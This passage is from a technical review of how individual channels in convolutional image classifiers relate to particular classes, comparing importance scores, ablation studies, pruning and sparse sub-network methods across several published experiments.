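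One training run of 30 epochs on CIFAR-10, or 9 on ImageNet, produces masks for all classes at once. The label of each image determines which mask values the network uses, so the network can learn to infer the label from the masks instead of recognising what the image shows. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by mixing in the masks of the other classes with random strengths. Without the mixing, training converged within a single epoch, and a ResNet-56 pruned using the resulting masks was 2.1 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the original. With the mixing, the pruned network was 0.3 points more accurate than the original. Using one mask value per channel for all classes lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, which is some evidence that the values for separate classes contain useful information.

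The network's weights also change while it learns the masks, so the ranking applies to the retrained network and may not hold for the original network.

### Five scores for the same five channels

On the cat picture, even the top-ranked channel depends on which score is used. The table lists the values from the examples above. The average baseline is the mean over equal numbers of cats and dogs, and the decision is whether the cat score is higher than the dog score.

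| Channel | Selectivity for cats | Cat weight | Contribution from zero | Contribution from average | Shapley value for decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 1 | 4.00 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −0.60 | −0.4 | −0.20 | 0.30 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.9 | 1.80 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Ranked first | Channel 5 | Channel 1 | Channel 1 | Channel 4 | Channel 4 |

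Channel 5 is the right choice for telling cats from dogs, and channel 4 for stopping the network from recognising this cat. Any list of "the top ten channels for a class" likewise depends on the score used to make it, so it can't be substituted for a list made with another score. None of the scores directly measures whether other channels could compensate if one were removed, which *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* treats as a separate property.

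| Score | Question it answers | What it requires | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity, symmetric divergence | Does the channel respond differently to this class? | Labelled images | The network makes no use of the difference |
| Average precision | How well could this channel alone pick out the class? | Labelled images | Classes differ in how common they are |
| Class entropy | Does the channel fire for only a few classes? | Labelled images | The researcher needs to know which classes |
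| Firing rate | How often is the channel active for this class? | Labelled images | The channel is active for everything |
| Last-layer weight | How much does the class score rise per unit of activation? | Weights only | The channel is rarely active, or has similar weights for all classes |
| Filter norm | How large are the channel's incoming weights? | Weights only | Layers differ in scale, or the question concerns one class |
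| Activation × gradient | How would the score respond to a slightly weaker channel? | One backward pass per image | The score has levelled off |
| Integrated gradients | How much of the score's change from a baseline is due to the channel? | Many backward passes per image | The baseline doesn't suit the question |
| CHIP | Which channels best predict the class when others drop out at random? | About 100 gated runs per image | The penalty determines how many channels remain |
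| Shapley value | How much does the channel add, on average, to networks with other channels missing? | Thousands of rounds of removals | The ranking leaves out general-purpose channels |
| Learned class mask | Which channels stay strong for this class under a penalty? | Further training with labels | The masks reveal the label, or the network changes |

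## What removing channels does to one class

Researchers can test directly whether a network needs a channel by setting the channel's output to zero and rerunning the test images without retraining. Two groups published such experiments in 2018 and reached almost opposite conclusions about class-selective channels, largely because one group measured performance over all classes together and the other measured it for each class separately.

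### Small losses overall, large losses for a few classes

A large network can memorise its training images even when their labels are random. Morcos and colleagues suspected that a network that memorises depends more on individual channels. As they removed more channels, networks trained on random labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true ones. Similarly, among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, the five that did best on new images withstood channel removal better than the five that did worst.

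Morcos and colleagues then compared each unit's selectivity with the damage from removing it, measured as the rise in the network's error on test images. In a small fully connected network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.095, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers, where channels are more selective, showed no correlation. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels was again no more harmful than removing others. They concluded that highly selective channels might even harm a network, and that studying these channels to understand networks could be misleading.

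Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated the test class by class. Their main network was an AlexNet trained on Places365, a dataset of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One channel in its fifth and last convolutional layer, conv5, responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15. Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points and also lowered it on "fountain" and "hot spring". For more than half of the channels in conv5, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

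The two results are consistent because even a large change in one class barely affects an average over 365 classes. A loss of 50 points in a single class lowers the average by 0.14. Removing the bed channel lowered the average by 0.2 points, which corresponds to a total loss of about 73 points over all classes, and "youth hostel" and "bedroom" account for roughly half of that. Some classes also gained slightly when a channel was removed, which reduced the average loss further. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the earlier finding about overall accuracy, including that selective channels tend to matter less to it, and disputed only the inference that selective channels are unimportant.

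### How well selectivity predicts the damage

For each channel, Zhou and colleagues measured the largest drop in accuracy that removing it caused in any class, and found that more selective channels tended to cause larger drops. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, replied that the correlation was statistically significant but weak, with a magnitude of about 0.22. A correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Some highly selective channels were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

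Selectivity is a better guide to which class a channel might matter for. Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of AlexNet from different random starting points. They fitted a simple classifier to the channels of three copies, using a channel's selectivity for every class to predict which class its removal would hurt most. The classifier was right for 38% of channels in the other two copies, far better than guessing among 365 classes. Predictions based on class correlation, or on how well a channel matched a visual concept such as "bed", were about equally accurate.

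Part of the original disagreement may come from analyzing channels from different layers together. Suppose two channels in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points respectively. Two channels in a late layer have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, removing the more selective channel does more damage, but across all four channels, higher selectivity tends to mean less damage. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found this kind of reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, in fully connected networks trained on small images. Selectivity was a poor guide to damage when they ranked the neurons of a whole network together, but a useful one within single layers of networks with ReLU.

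This explanation is incomplete, because Morcos and colleagues also examined layers separately and found no relation in the later ones. A second difference is that Amjad and colleagues removed neurons cumulatively, starting from the top or bottom of a ranking. They argued that removing a single neuron reveals little in a network with many spare ones.

The effect of removing channels also depends on when in training they are removed. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* tracked a ResNet-50 through training and found that selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply in the first few epochs, then subsided. Removing selective channels from those layers did much more damage during that phase than later. Selective channels in the early layers of a trained network may therefore be left over from a period when the network depended on them.

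### Channels compared with arbitrary directions

A layer's activations at one position form a list $z$ with one number per channel. Removing a channel sets one of these numbers to zero, but we can equally well remove a mixture of channels. If $r$ is a list of weights whose squares sum to 1, then removing the direction $r$ gives

$$z' = z - (r \cdot z)\, r.$$

A channel is a direction in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. If other directions were just as important to individual classes, channels would not be special, and we could learn little from the bed result about how the network organises its information.

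Zhou and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the activations, which gives as many new directions as there are channels, all at right angles to one another. They removed one direction at a time and rotated the result back. The rotation itself does no harm, because rotating back without removing a direction restores the original activations exactly.

Suppose an idealised layer has 100 classes and 100 channels, where each channel outputs 1 for its own class and 0 for all others, and the class scores are the channel values. Removing one channel makes its class unrecognisable and leaves the other 99 intact. Removing a direction with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 on every channel lowers the correct class's score from 1 to 0.99 and raises no other score above 0.01, so the network still classifies every image correctly. If each class were instead spread evenly over the channels, we would expect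 removing a channel to do about as much damage as removing a random direction.

In conv5 of AlexNet and the last group of layers in ResNet-18, removing a channel typically reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did, but the difference in overall accuracy was tiny. The comparison is fair in two respects. The random directions come from a rotation, which preserves lengths, so the squared changes to the activations have the same total across all channels as across all random directions. The worst class is also chosen from the same classes and test images in both cases, so chance inflates both losses.

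The control is therefore evidence that information about particular classes is more concentrated in single channels than in arbitrary mixtures of them, but it does not show that channels are the best directions to examine. Some combination of three channels might be tied more closely to "bedroom" than any single channel is, and a random rotation of a layer with hundreds of channels would almost certainly not include that combination.

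### Removing several channels at once

A network that loses 15 points on "bedroom" keeps most of its accuracy on that class. To see how a class depends on a group of channels, Zhou and colleagues used a greedy search, which at each step removes the channel whose loss most lowers accuracy on the chosen class. Averaged over classes, removing 5 channels of conv5 lowered accuracy by about 28 points, and removing 10 lowered it by more than 40. For some classes, accuracy was very low after 10 to 15 removals. Removing the same number of random channels made almost no difference.

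In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) extended the test to VGG-16, also trained on Places365, and added the reverse experiment of keeping only the most important channels. They ranked the 512 channels of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on a class. For "ski resort", the top four respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The first results column gives accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing scores 50%. The second gives accuracy at naming the right scene out of 365.

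| Channels removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other classes behaved similarly. Removing the top 20 channels for a class reduced its two-way accuracy to 53.0% on average, and keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6 points on average. By this measure, a class's top 20 channels, which are 4% of the layer, are necessary and nearly sufficient.

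However, this measure can make the remaining channels look more effective than they are. A score of 77.7% could mean that the reduced network accepts 55% of ski resorts and nothing else, or that it accepts every ski resort and 45% of all other scenes. The second is a serious possibility, since the reduced network identifies the right scene only 2.1% of the time.

The small fall in overall accuracy after removing the top 20 channels does not show that the damage was confined to ski resorts either. An average fall of 0.7 points over 365 classes adds up to about 256 points, enough for several related scenes to lose as much as the bedrooms did. Some overlap is unavoidable, because the average channel is on the top-20 lists of about 14 classes. Bau and colleagues also found that channels important to many classes matched recognisable concepts better than channels important to one class or none.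 The snow channel, for example, can serve several classes.

Bau and colleagues found some independent support for the removal tests in adversarial attacks, which change an image too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the network misclassify it. They altered a photograph of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom. Activations fell in the channels for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in the channels for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 attacked images, the channels that changed most were the ones the removal tests had identified as important to the original class or the false one.

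*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* uses an approach from neuroscience, in which researchers damage a small region of a brain and observe which abilities suffer. One of its two networks classifies MNIST digits with 94.6% accuracy and has only 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing one of these units lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points, with losses of more than 80 points on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Removing another mainly affected the digit 1, and removing a third lowered overall accuracy by only 1.4 points. Removing a fourth lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points.

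Removing two units together often did more damage than the sum of removing each one alone. Removing one pair made the network misread more than half of the sixes it had read correctly with either unit missing alone. So a single removal can have little effect because another unit carries similar information. In 20 more networks trained from different random starting weights, the digits that depended heavily on a few units varied from one network to the next, so a map of one network's important units does not describe its architecture in general.

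In the second network, VGG-19, the researchers removed groups of similar filters. Two of the deeper layers were much more sensitive to this than the rest, and most classes got worse, though some improved. Retraining repaired nearly all of the damage. After a quarter of the filters in either sensitive layer were removed, one more epoch of training brought top-5 accuracy (how often the correct class is among the network's five best guesses) to within a percentage point of its original value. This suggests that a network of this design can be trained to do nearly as well without the removed filters, even though the original trained network relied on them.

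Recent studies with newer methods of choosing channels have found similar class-specific damage. Melander and colleagues, for example, greatly reduced a ResNet-50's recognition of black widow spiders by removing 2% of the channels, with little effect on other classes. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports a similar effect in a general-purpose audio model, where removing 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz affected classification more selectively than removing random neurons. Accuracy on country and pop improved, perhaps because the removed neurons had been causing the model to misclassify some of those recordings.

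### Channels that a probe picks and channels that the network needs

Probes are another way to pick channels for a class. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, tested whether the units that best let a probe identify a class are also the ones whose removal hurts the network's performance on that class. They used AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, all trained on ImageNet.

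For each class and layer, they divided the units into four bands by selectivity, here the difference between a unit's average activation for the class and for other classes. They then divided each band into four by average activation over all images, which gave 16 groups of equal size. They trained a probe on each group and, separately, set the whole group to zero. They measured the damage from zeroing by how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all 1,000 classes.

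Probes did best on groups of channels that responded either much more strongly or much more weakly to the class than to others. Removing the weakly responding groups did not affect recognition of the class. Removing the group that was both most selective for the class and most active consistently did the most damage. In AlexNet's third convolutional layer, removing this group lowered the correct answer for pictures of bookcases by nearly 300 places in the network's ranking. For the junco, a small bird, removing any one group in any layer lowered the correct answer by no more than 60 places. The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16. Several other groups also mattered in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, although Hayne and colleagues tested 50 classes on AlexNet and only eight on the other three networks.

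This result gives one reason why selectivity alone predicted damage so poorly in the earlier studies, which had grouped strongly and weakly active channels together. It also shows that a class can be easy to identify from units that the network does not need.

Part of the result follows from the method, though. A unit that responds to most things but not to juncos is already close to zero when the picture shows a junco, so setting it to zero changes almost nothing. Its low value may still help the network rule out other birds. Testing this would require raising the unit to the level it has for those birds and checking whether the network stops recognising the junco. Conversely, zeroing a very active unit changes the next layer's input a lot, and large changes tend to do more damage whatever the unit represents.

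Activity also only partly explains a unit's importance. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) found a correlation of 0.66 between a unit's activation and the network's reliance on it, but many highly active units had little importance. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, which examined small convolutional networks, likewise concluded that activity, selectivity and the damage caused by removal are each insufficient to identify an important unit. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) repaired neurons instead of removing them. It identified 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle, a grainy kind of image noise, in a network that reconstructs images, but restoring them did not improve the reconstruction.

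### Zero is also a signal

When a channel is set to zero, the next layer still receives a value, and that value may have a meaning. A waterfall channel, for example, normally outputs zero for a picture without a waterfall. Removing a channel can therefore have two effects, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes the information that the channel carried, while spoofing inserts false information, which can make the network treat the image as a different one or put later layers into a state that never occurred in training.

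In the five-channel network from the earlier sections, the value that replaces a removed channel can change the result. Channel 4 outputs 2 for the cat picture and 0.5 for an average dog. With channel 4 set to zero, the network misclassifies the cat as a dog by a margin of 0.1. With it fixed at 1.25, the average over equal numbers of cats and dogs, the cat picture scores 5.28 for "cat" and 4.38 for "dog", and the network classifies both the cat and the average dog correctly. Any constant between about 0.13 and 2.4 leaves both answers correct. A constant carries no information about the picture, so the network can tell these two animals apart without information from channel 4. Setting the channel to zero makes it look necessary because a very low value there counts as evidence for "dog".

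Li and Janson's remedy is to replace the component with whichever constant does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M_a(x),\, M(x))\big],$$

where $M(x)$ is the intact network's output, $M_a(x)$ is the output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. Any damage beyond this minimum must come from spoofing, since another constant removes just as much information and does less harm. In GPT-2, an early language model, the minimum damage for a typical component was 11% of the damage from zeroing and 33% of the damage from using the average.

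These percentages may not carry over to convolutional networks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for a component of a language model, but a channel after ReLU often outputs exactly zero. That may be why setting channels to zero did less damage than setting them to their average in the CIFAR-10 networks of Morcos and colleagues. Zero is still misleading for a photograph of a waterfall, because it falsely signals that no waterfall is present. Some of the 50 points that "waterfall" lost may come from this false signal, and the zeroing test cannot separate its effect from the loss of information.

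### Worst cases and small samples

The largest loss in any class is a maximum over hundreds of measurements, so it will be well above zero even if a channel has no special connection to any class. Suppose that removing a channel changes a random 2% of images from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right, leaving overall accuracy the same. The largest apparent loss would be about 4 points on Places365, which has 365 classes with 200 test images each, and about 10 points on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes with only 50 test images each. If 5% of images changed each way, the figures would be roughly 7 and 15 points.

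A worst-class drop of 10 points could easily be noise on ImageNet, but it is harder to attribute to noise on Places, where the 23-point drop from removing the bed channel represents 46 photographs of youth hostels. The affected classes also make sense, since hostels and bedrooms are unlikely to have come up by chance for a channel that responds to beds.

A class may also lose more accuracy than others because it was already hard to classify. In two of the three networks in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, the classes with the most errors also lost the most accuracy when the researchers removed random units. If the network recognises a class by narrow margins, almost any disturbance will make it misclassify many of that class's images. The evidence is weak, because each network had only ten classes and the third network showed no such relation.

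The greedy search can also exaggerate the damage. Finding ten channels in a layer of 256 means trying about 2,500 removals and keeping the most damaging one at each step. If the same images are used for both the search and the measurement, some channels will be chosen by chance, and the loss in accuracy will look larger than it would on new photographs. Bau and colleagues avoided this for "ski resort" by ranking the channels on training images and measuring accuracy on others. Even with separate images, a greedy search only estimates the worst case. Removing ten channels selected this way can severely reduce accuracy on a class, while removing ten at random does not, but neither result gives the number of channels that normally contribute to the class.

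In larger networks, the effect of a single unit can be too small to rank. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) scored a language model's neurons by removing them and measuring the effect on each half of a dataset. The two halves gave almost unrelated rankings of single neurons, with a correlation of 0.059, but similar rankings of groups of 100 neurons, with a correlation of 0.781. In 90% of cases, the effect of removing a group also had the opposite sign from the sum of its members' individual effects. Repeating the ranking on a second set of images would be an equally useful check for lists of channels per class, and it takes little extra work.

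### Disturbances of the same size

Removing random channels is a weak control for removing channels that matter to a class, because many random channels are inactive on that class's images and removing them has little effect. A stricter control disturbs the network by the same amount in the same place without removing the same information.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, built such a control for recent image classifiers. MambaVision combines attention, which relates patches of an image to one another, with Mamba layers, which process the patches as a sequence. The researchers replaced the output of one block of the network with its average and recorded how far this moved each channel. They then applied the same changes to the intact network, but shuffled them among the channels. The shuffled disturbance is exactly as large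 as the real one but is unrelated to what the block computed.

Over all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, removing a block and shuffling it did nearly the same damage in the smallest MambaVision model. The block whose removal did the most damage, 1.13 points, would normally count as the most important in the network, but shuffling it did 1.29 points of damage. In DeiT-Small, a classifier that uses attention without Mamba layers, removal did up to 4.2 points more damage than shuffling, so the control can detect lost information when it matters. A single shuffle isn't enough, because the result can change substantially with more shuffles. For one block in Swin-T, another network, the estimated damage from lost information was 1.65 points after the first shuffle but 0.32 when averaged over ten.

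Removing all six attention blocks of the smallest MambaVision together caused a loss of 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the losses from removing each block separately. The harsher of two shuffled versions lost only 7.8 points. The blocks clearly carried information that the network needed, but removing them one at a time had not revealed it.

These experiments concern whole blocks and overall accuracy, so they don't overturn the results for individual channels and classes, but they do suggest a control that would strengthen those results. For the bed channel, the control would shift the activations on each bedroom photograph by as much as the removal does, but in a random direction. The rotation test of Zhou and colleagues is similar, but it equalises the disturbance only over the whole layer. A bed channel changes a lot on bedroom photographs and very little on others, whereas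 a random direction spreads its changes over all classes. Some of the difference between their effects could therefore be due to the size of the disturbance on bedrooms.

Even with better controls, a negative result does not prove that a channel is unimportant. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) makes this point for redundant codes, where a component can look dispensable only because others carry the same information.

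## How few channels are enough to recognise a class

In 2014, Agrawal and colleagues published the first counts of how many channels it takes to recognise a class. As in their search for grandmother cells, they described each object by the strongest response of each of the 256 filters in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer. The objects came from PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in which a labelled box surrounds each object. Using only the strongest responses discards position but lowers accuracy only slightly. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 43.2% for a classifier using the layer's full grids to 41.5% for one using only the strongest responses.

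They first trained a linear classifier for each class on all 256 numbers and ranked the filters by the absolute size of their weights. They then trained new classifiers on the top filter alone, the top two, the top three, and so on in larger steps. The table shows how many filters it took to reach 50% and 90% of the full layer's average precision.

| Class | Filters for 50% of full performance | Filters for 90% |
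|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Horse | 10 | 45 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |
| Median of all 20 classes | 10 | 40 |

These counts are rough, partly because Agrawal and colleagues tried no sizes between 50 and 80, so the 80 filters for birds could be as few as 51. Ranking filters by weight also doesn't guarantee the best set of a given size, and a better search might find a smaller set that works as well. The single filter for "person" is less impressive than it looks, because people make up more than a third of the objects in PASCAL VOC. A filter that responded at random would have an average precision above 0.33 for that class, and the target, half of full performance, can't be above 0.5.

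Whether 40 filters is many or few depends on the comparison. Agrawal and colleagues compared it with one, the number that a grandmother cell would need. They called a code distributed if no single feature identifies the class but a group of features does, and most classes had such a code. But 40 is 16% of the layer's 256 filters, so someone could also reasonably call the code sparse.

Agrawal and colleagues also took the top 50 filters for each of the 20 classes and measured what fraction of them each pair of classes shared. They found little overlap, with more between related classes, and took this as further evidence of a distributed code. But the average overlap can't be very small, because all the classes draw on the same 256 filters. Twenty lists of 50 have 1,000 entries, so the average filter is on about four lists. Even if the entries are spread as evenly as possible over the filters,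 the average overlap is 0.154, compared with an expected 0.195, or about ten filters, for two random sets of 50.

### Frozen network, new probe or further training

Agrawal and colleagues got their counts from probes, so AlexNet's own later layers might need more filters. Other studies use different tests to show that a few channels are enough, and the same channels can pass one test and fail another.

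| Procedure | What changes | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the channels and freeze the network | The other channels go to zero or another constant | The original network can recognise the class from these channels |
| Train a probe on the channels | A new classifier replaces the later layers | The channels carry enough information to identify the class |
| Fine-tune the reduced network | Training adjusts the remaining weights, often including the filters | A network with this many channels can learn the class |

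If only channel 5 of the five-channel network remains, a probe can tell cats from dogs but the frozen network can't, as explained earlier. If only channel 2 remains, and it outputs 1 for both animals, a probe fails too. Fine-tuning could still succeed, because training can change the channel's filter until it responds to something that only cats have.

Success after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence about the original network, as the quick recovery of the retrained VGG-19 showed. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, rule out fine-tuning for this reason. Their method either keeps each weight at its original value or sets it to zero, so whatever the reduced network computes was already present in the original.

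Freezing the network creates a different problem, because a test that uses only images of the class in question can accept channels that don't distinguish that class from others. Channel 1, 2 or 4 alone is enough to classify the cat picture correctly, but the network then also classifies the average dog as a cat. To get both animals right, it needs channel 3, which there would be no reason to keep in a test on cats alone because it lowers the cat score. Channels 3 and 4 together classify the cat correctly by a margin of 1.0 and the dog by 2.0.

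### One class among ten or a thousand

The number of competing classes also affects how many channels are needed. In *DRNet*, Hu, An and colleagues (2019) trained a VGG16 that was 73.8% accurate on CIFAR-100 when it chose among all 100 classes. They then tested it on 200 random pairs of classes, using only images from each pair and allowing only those two answers. Its average accuracy rose to 98.15% before they removed any channels. A network that separates two classes this accurately can lose many channels before it starts to confuse them.

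The sparse last layers of Wong and colleagues show how this affects the count. To fit them, the researchers added a penalty known as the elastic net to the classification error:

$$\lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert\beta\rVert_1\right].$$

Here $\beta$ is the list of weights in the last layer, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between shrinking large weights and making small ones exactly zero. As $\lambda$ increases, the layer goes from using nearly all the channels to using none. Wong and colleagues fitted a series of layers between these extremes and chose the sparsest one whose accuracy on held-out images was within 5% of the best. Their figure of 20 to 30 channels per class on ImageNet therefore depends on how much accuracy loss they allowed.

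They repeated the experiment on a ResNet-50 trained to distinguish only ten kinds of scene, where guessing would be right 10% of the time:

| Last layer, ten classes | All channels | Only the 10 largest weights per class | All but those 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, dense | 83.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Refitted, sparse | 77.4% | 77.4% | 10.0% |

In the ten-class network, keeping only the ten largest weights per class in the original layer preserves all of the network's accuracy. In the 1,000-class network, keeping the same number per class reduced accuracy from 74.0% to 58.5%. The two networks were also trained on different images, which may explain part of this difference. The remaining channels of the ten-class network are almost enough to preserve its accuracy too, so being sufficient doesn't make a set of channels special.

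The number of channels needed also depends on how the network was trained. Wong and colleagues tested an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks. When they kept only the ten largest weights per class, its accuracy fell from 61.2% to 29.0% with the original last layer and from 60.0% to 45.8% with the refitted one. Ten channels per class were nearly enough for the ordinary ResNet-50, which distinguishes the same 1,000 classes and lost only 2.5 points with its refitted layer.

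### Groups of channels that contribute together

Melander and colleagues looked for small sets of channels by grouping channels that contribute to the same decisions. Their method, CODEC (contribution decomposition), starts from the contributions discussed earlier, with one number per channel for each of the 50,000 images. Computing them for all 16 blocks of a ResNet-50 took about four hours on one graphics processor.

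The Hoyer index, by which these contributions were sparser than activations, is not a count of channels, but we can translate it into one for a simple case. If $m$ of $n$ channels contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, the index is

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n}-\sqrt{m}}{\sqrt{n}-1}.$$

In a layer with 2,048 channels, an index of 0.5 corresponds to about 535 equal contributors, and an index of 0.9 to about 29. A layer can therefore have a fairly high index while hundreds of channels contribute to each decision.

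Melander and colleagues also checked whether evidence shared with rival classes, like that of channel 1, affected the result. When they used a contrastive target, which compares one score with others, the contributions were about as sparse as before. Sparsity is also roughly similar for the two targets in the five-channel network, with an index of 0.64 for contributions to the cat score and 0.57 for contributions to the margin.

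The effects of channels also became more consistent with depth. In the early blocks, a channel that strongly raised the top score at some positions in an image tended to lower it strongly at others. This link weakened in later blocks, where more channels either mainly raised or mainly lowered the score. Melander and colleagues suggest that early channels need both effects because edges and textures at neighbouring positions are highly correlated, and the network has to remove that repetition.

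To find the groups, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions. An autoencoder is a small network that compresses its input into a code and then reconstructs the input from the code. If $c$ is the list of channel contributions for one image, the autoencoder minimises

$$\lVert c - Dz\rVert_2^2,$$

where each column of $D$ is a "mode", a fixed mixture of channels, and $z$ is the list of loadings, which give the strength of each mode in that image. A loading below a threshold becomes zero, so each image uses only some of the modes. In the five-channel network, one mode might combine channels 1 and 4, because both contribute to the cat score. The standard version had three times as many modes as channels. Reconstructions explained 85% of the variance in the contributions on average, and the results changed little when the researchers varied the random seed or the strength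 of the penalties.

The autoencoder received no class labels. Melander and colleagues afterwards compared each mode's loadings with the labels and picked the mode most correlated with each class. These modes matched classes better than single channels did. They also matched better than modes built from activations, especially in the middle of the network. Grouping channels wouldn't improve the match if each class depended on one dedicated channel, so this result suggests that classes depend on a pattern across several channels, even at depths where contributions are sparse.

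The researchers then ran two tests on the frozen network. In the first, they removed the channels with the largest weights in a class's mode and measured accuracy on that class and on a randomly chosen other class. In the second, they kept those channels and removed the rest of the layer. Channels chosen by contributions did better in both tests than channels chosen by activations, and removing fewer of them was enough to destroy recognition of the target class. Removal became much more effective between the sixth and seventh blocks, which may mean that the network starts to organise information by class around that depth.

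In the black widow case, 2% of the channels means between 5 and 41 per block, because the blocks of a ResNet-50 output between 256 and 2,048 channels. Accuracy on other classes hardly changed, but those classes were chosen at random, and only a handful of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are other spiders. The test would therefore rarely detect damage to tarantulas or garden spiders.

In the keep-only test, the reduced networks classified only the target class accurately. A network that labelled every photograph "black widow" would produce the same result, so the per-class accuracy that Melander and colleagues measured can't show whether the reduced networks recognise the class. Their method may even make such networks more likely, because the modes contain only positive contributions. For cats in the five-channel example, it would keep channels 1 and 4 and discard channel 3, and the network would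 then classify the average dog as a cat. The removal test doesn't have this weakness, so CODEC provides better evidence that a small group of channels is necessary than that it is enough.

### Sub-networks that run through every layer

Keeping only 40 channels in one layer leaves all the earlier layers intact, and those 40 channels may depend on nearly everything below them. Researchers have to remove parts of every layer to measure how much of the whole network is needed to recognise a class.

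Hamblin and colleagues did this for single channels instead of classes. They removed kernels, the parts of a filter that each connect one channel to one channel in the next layer. For each target channel, they scored every kernel by the absolute value of activation times gradient and kept the highest-scoring ones. They measured success by the correlation between the target's activations in the original and reduced networks over 2,000 images.

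They tested the method on AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18. Choosing kernels by gradient-based scores preserved the target channels better than choosing them by the size of their weights. In an AlexNet trained under a penalty that favours sparse connections, half of the relevant kernels were enough for a correlation above 0.99 for every channel in the last three convolutional layers. With fewer than about a fifth of the kernels, some channels changed beyond recognition, while others still matched their original behaviour with one kernel in a thousand. One AlexNet channel had 12,864 kernels leading to it, but 13 of them reproduced its activations closely. With so few connections, the researchers could draw the whole sub-network and see that the channel mainly detects a magenta dot, although the usual visualisation suggested something more complicated.

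A high correlation doesn't mean that the rest of the network could use the reduced channel. If every activation were half its original size, the correlation would still be 1, but the next layer would receive the wrong values. This matters more for classes, because a class score has to exceed the other classes' scores as well as rise and fall with the right images.

Hamblin and colleagues also found that one channel can contain several separable computations. A polysemantic AlexNet channel responded to both the faces of terriers and metal cylinders with horizontal lines. When they kept the kernels that mattered for terriers, the response to cylinders deteriorated much sooner than the response to terriers, and keeping the kernels that mattered for cylinders had the opposite effect. The two sub-networks shared their first-layer kernels but differed in later layers. As a control, they divided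 the images at random, and the two sub-networks were nearly identical. A class that uses the channel only to detect terriers needs only some of the connections behind it, so counting whole channels can overstate how much of the network a class needs.

Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, extended the method to all 1,000 classes of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each class they proceeded as follows:

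1. Estimate how much each connection contributes to the class score, and average the estimates over images. Four images per class were enough for a stable ranking.
2. Remove connections from the lowest-ranked upwards, first in the fully connected layers and then in the convolutional ones.
3. After each round of removal, adjust one number, a bias that shifts the class score up or down. Removing connections can move the score by a constant amount for all images, and the bias corrects for this.
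4. Stop when accuracy falls below a chosen threshold.

To measure accuracy, they took the score for a class from its sub-network and the other 999 scores from the intact network. Accuracy was the share of the class's images that this combination recognised, minus the share of other images that it wrongly assigned to the class. In the five-channel example, a sub-network with only channel 4 might recognise every cat but also classify every dog as a cat, which would give it an accuracy of zero.

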